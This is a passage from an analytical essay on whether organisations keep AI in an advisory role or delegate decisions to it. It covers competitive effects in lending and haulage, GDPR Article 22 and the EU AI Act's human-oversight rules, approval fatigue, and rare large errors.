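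Another option is to let the AI choose when to involve a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI models shared control of a maze game with human partners, who were four of the researchers. On each turn, the model either moved its own piece or passed the move to the person. Three capable models almost always made the first move when their route was at least as short as the person's. When the person's route was shorter, they passed the first move to the person about 80% of the time. A much weaker model showed no such pattern.

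The models could do this because their input included the whole maze and both positions. A credit model has no data showing that an officer knows about the roadworks outside a bakery, so it has no basis for referring the case to her. This method should work better for sending people hard cases than for finding cases where they have private information.

### The same share in two markets

An advisory share close to 1 can be enough for an organisation to compete, but it doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a lender's decisions are worth 100 when people work unaided, 119 when AI advises them and 120 when AI decides. The advisory share is then 19/20, or 0.95. If profit is proportional to the quality of decisions, the advised lender earns $11.9 million when a rival that delegates to AI earns $12 million, a gap it can survive for a long time. Even if the two lenders started at the same size and grew by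 19% and 20% a year, the advised lender would be only 8% smaller after ten years.

Now suppose haulage firms compete for loads at a fixed price, and each load goes to the first firm to accept it. Unaided staff take 21 minutes, advised staff take 2, and an AI with authority to accept takes 1. Advice saves 19 of the 20 minutes that delegation would save, so the share is again 0.95. But the firm that delegates wins every load. With 1,000 loads a month at a profit of $50 each, it earns $50,000 a month and the advised firm earns nothing.

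The advisory share of profit in the second market is therefore 0, although the share of speed is 0.95. An organisation has to measure what customers or opponents respond to. It also has to know what its rivals do, because the advised haulier would win every load against firms without AI.

Many markets reward both speed and the quality of decisions. Suppose 30% of borrowers take the first offer they get, and the two lenders divide the rest in proportion to the quality of their decisions, 119 to 120. The advised lender, whose offer always comes second, gets only 35% of the borrowers. A small amount of competition on speed can hurt a firm far more than making slightly worse decisions.

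### Laws that bind every rival

If the law required a person to approve every load, both hauliers would take two minutes and could expect about $25,000 each. Shippers would wait a minute longer, but neither firm would lose business to the other by keeping people in charge.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is a law of this kind. *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* sets out people's right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right can cover the refusal of a loan but not the choice of which car part to stock.

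The exceptions are broad. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a company may automate such decisions if the person expressly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if the law authorises it. The company must then provide safeguards, which may include human intervention. A lender that qualifies can therefore let AI decide and have officers review the cases of applicants who ask.

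Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only gives people a right they have to invoke (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022, *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*). This affects competition because a prohibition binds every lender from the start, but if Article 22 only gives a right and few customers invoke it, a lender that delegates decisions to AI keeps nearly all of its advantage.

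The European Commission has proposed loosening the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

The word "solely" leaves a gap in the rule, which may not cover decisions with some human involvement. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that most AI systems probably fall outside the rule for this reason. But the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

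Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, does not yet apply. According to the amended dates on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses, such as judging a person's creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission may limit the requirement for some products that other laws already make equally safe.

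Older systems also have an advantage. A system already in use when the rules start to apply is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A lender with an exempt system could therefore compete for years against one whose new system must comply.

Article 14 does not require humans to approve every decision. Mitchell and colleagues list its main requirements, which include that overseers can interpret the AI's outputs, watch for automation bias, and override or reverse a result. Having humans review only exceptions might meet these requirements, so the article does not generally remove the advantage of delegating decisions to AI.

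Laws also differ between countries. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* records that the UK has replaced Article 22 with its own Articles 22A to 22D. This difference matters little for lenders that compete within one country, but an army can't count on its enemy obeying the same law. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes a defence project that can't move from human approval to monitoring, however good its technology becomes, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

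### Is the gain really from advice?

One objection to the high advisory shares is that people may be approving the AI's decisions in name only, so the gains are really those of delegation. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention after an agent has repeatedly asked for permission. Even an attentive person may have little control. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who picks from a shortlist after an AI has ranked the candidates and removed the rest.

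The measured share of value kept can be much too high when staff approve decisions without examining them. Suppose a company measures a share of 0.95, but its staff examine only a fifth of the decisions, which are as valuable as the rest. If the share is 1 for the unexamined decisions, it is (0.95 − 0.8)/0.2, or 0.75, for the examined ones.

The objection doesn't fit the Swedish radiologists, Kenyan clinicians and Chinese loan officers, who often departed from the AI's advice. They were clearly making decisions, though not always good ones. The objection is much stronger for software and military targeting, where volume is high and there is little evidence of how carefully people check the AI's output.

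An organisation can check whether its reviewers scrutinise the AI's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and testing reviewers with planted errors. Reviewers also need the means to disagree. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually overrule the recommendation.

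A law that requires approval without such checks would favour careless firms. If one haulier's staff spend two minutes on each load and its rival's staff click "accept" after 70 seconds, the rival wins every load.

### What happens as the AI improves

A second objection is that AI limited to advising won't keep as large a share of its value as it does today, because as AI improves, people have less to add and each override is more likely to be a mistake. Suppose people are right in 70 of 100 cases unaided, and with advice they correct 30% of the AI's errors but overturn 5% of its correct answers.

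| AI's correct answers | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Advised people's correct answers | Advisory share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 82 | 1.20 |
| 95 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 91.75 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0.83 |

Overrides start to do more harm than good when the AI is right about 86% of the time. The objection is correct that the share falls, but here it falls only to 0.83, and advised people keep getting better in absolute terms. The final figure depends on how often people overturn correct answers, which can change. The radiologists who used AI to find blood clots rejected far fewer of its findings by the second year. If people in the example overturned only 2% of correct answers, the share with the 95%-accurate AI would be 0.98.

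A model that reasons better still lacks the private information people have, but companies can give it more of that information by connecting it to suppliers' messages or letting it interview borrowers. This access will probably shrink people's advantage faster than better analysis will.

The objection is strongest where people can't keep up with the volume of AI work. If AI agents can produce twice as many useful software changes while reviewers still check the same number, delegation gains more, and the share of that value kept when humans decide falls even if every review is perfect. Better automated tests would slow the fall.

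### Rare, large errors

A third objection is that short trials make delegation look too good because they seldom include the worst errors. But people do not automatically provide a safeguard against those errors. Suppose that in an ordinary year a bank earns 100 with unaided officers, 124 with advised officers and 130 with AI alone. Advice then keeps 24 of the 30 gained, a share of 0.8. The AI also has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs 1,000, or 10 a year on average.

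If advised officers prevent half of that loss, the averages are 119 with advice and 120 with AI alone, and the share rises to 0.95. If they prevent none of it, the average with advice is 114 and the share falls to 0.7. In this example, including rare errors raises the share only if advised officers prevent more than a fifth of the loss. Participants in the heart-sound experiment would have met that threshold, but the Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft would not have.

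Some large errors don't appear in any single company's accounts. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) discusses "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations use the same algorithm and society can be worse off even though each organisation decides more accurately. If loan officers at three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of sound borrowers, independently of one another, all three banks will refuse only one sound borrower in 1,000. If the banks instead share a model that wrongly refuses 5%, all three will refuse one in 20. Officers advised by the model would reduce these shared refusals only if they disagreed with it for different reasons.

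Delegation can also have safeguards, such as automatic loss limits and checks on weekly figures, so the fair comparison is between advice and delegation that has them.

People can also take back control when trouble starts. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulated a project in which one AI incident makes others more likely. People working with AI produced the highest final quality and the least volatility but at the highest cost, and the reverse was true of AI alone. A policy that switched between the two did better overall than either, though these were point estimates from a simulation. Switching requires people who can still do the work, so an organisation that may need them in an emergency has reason to keep giving them some ordinary cases.
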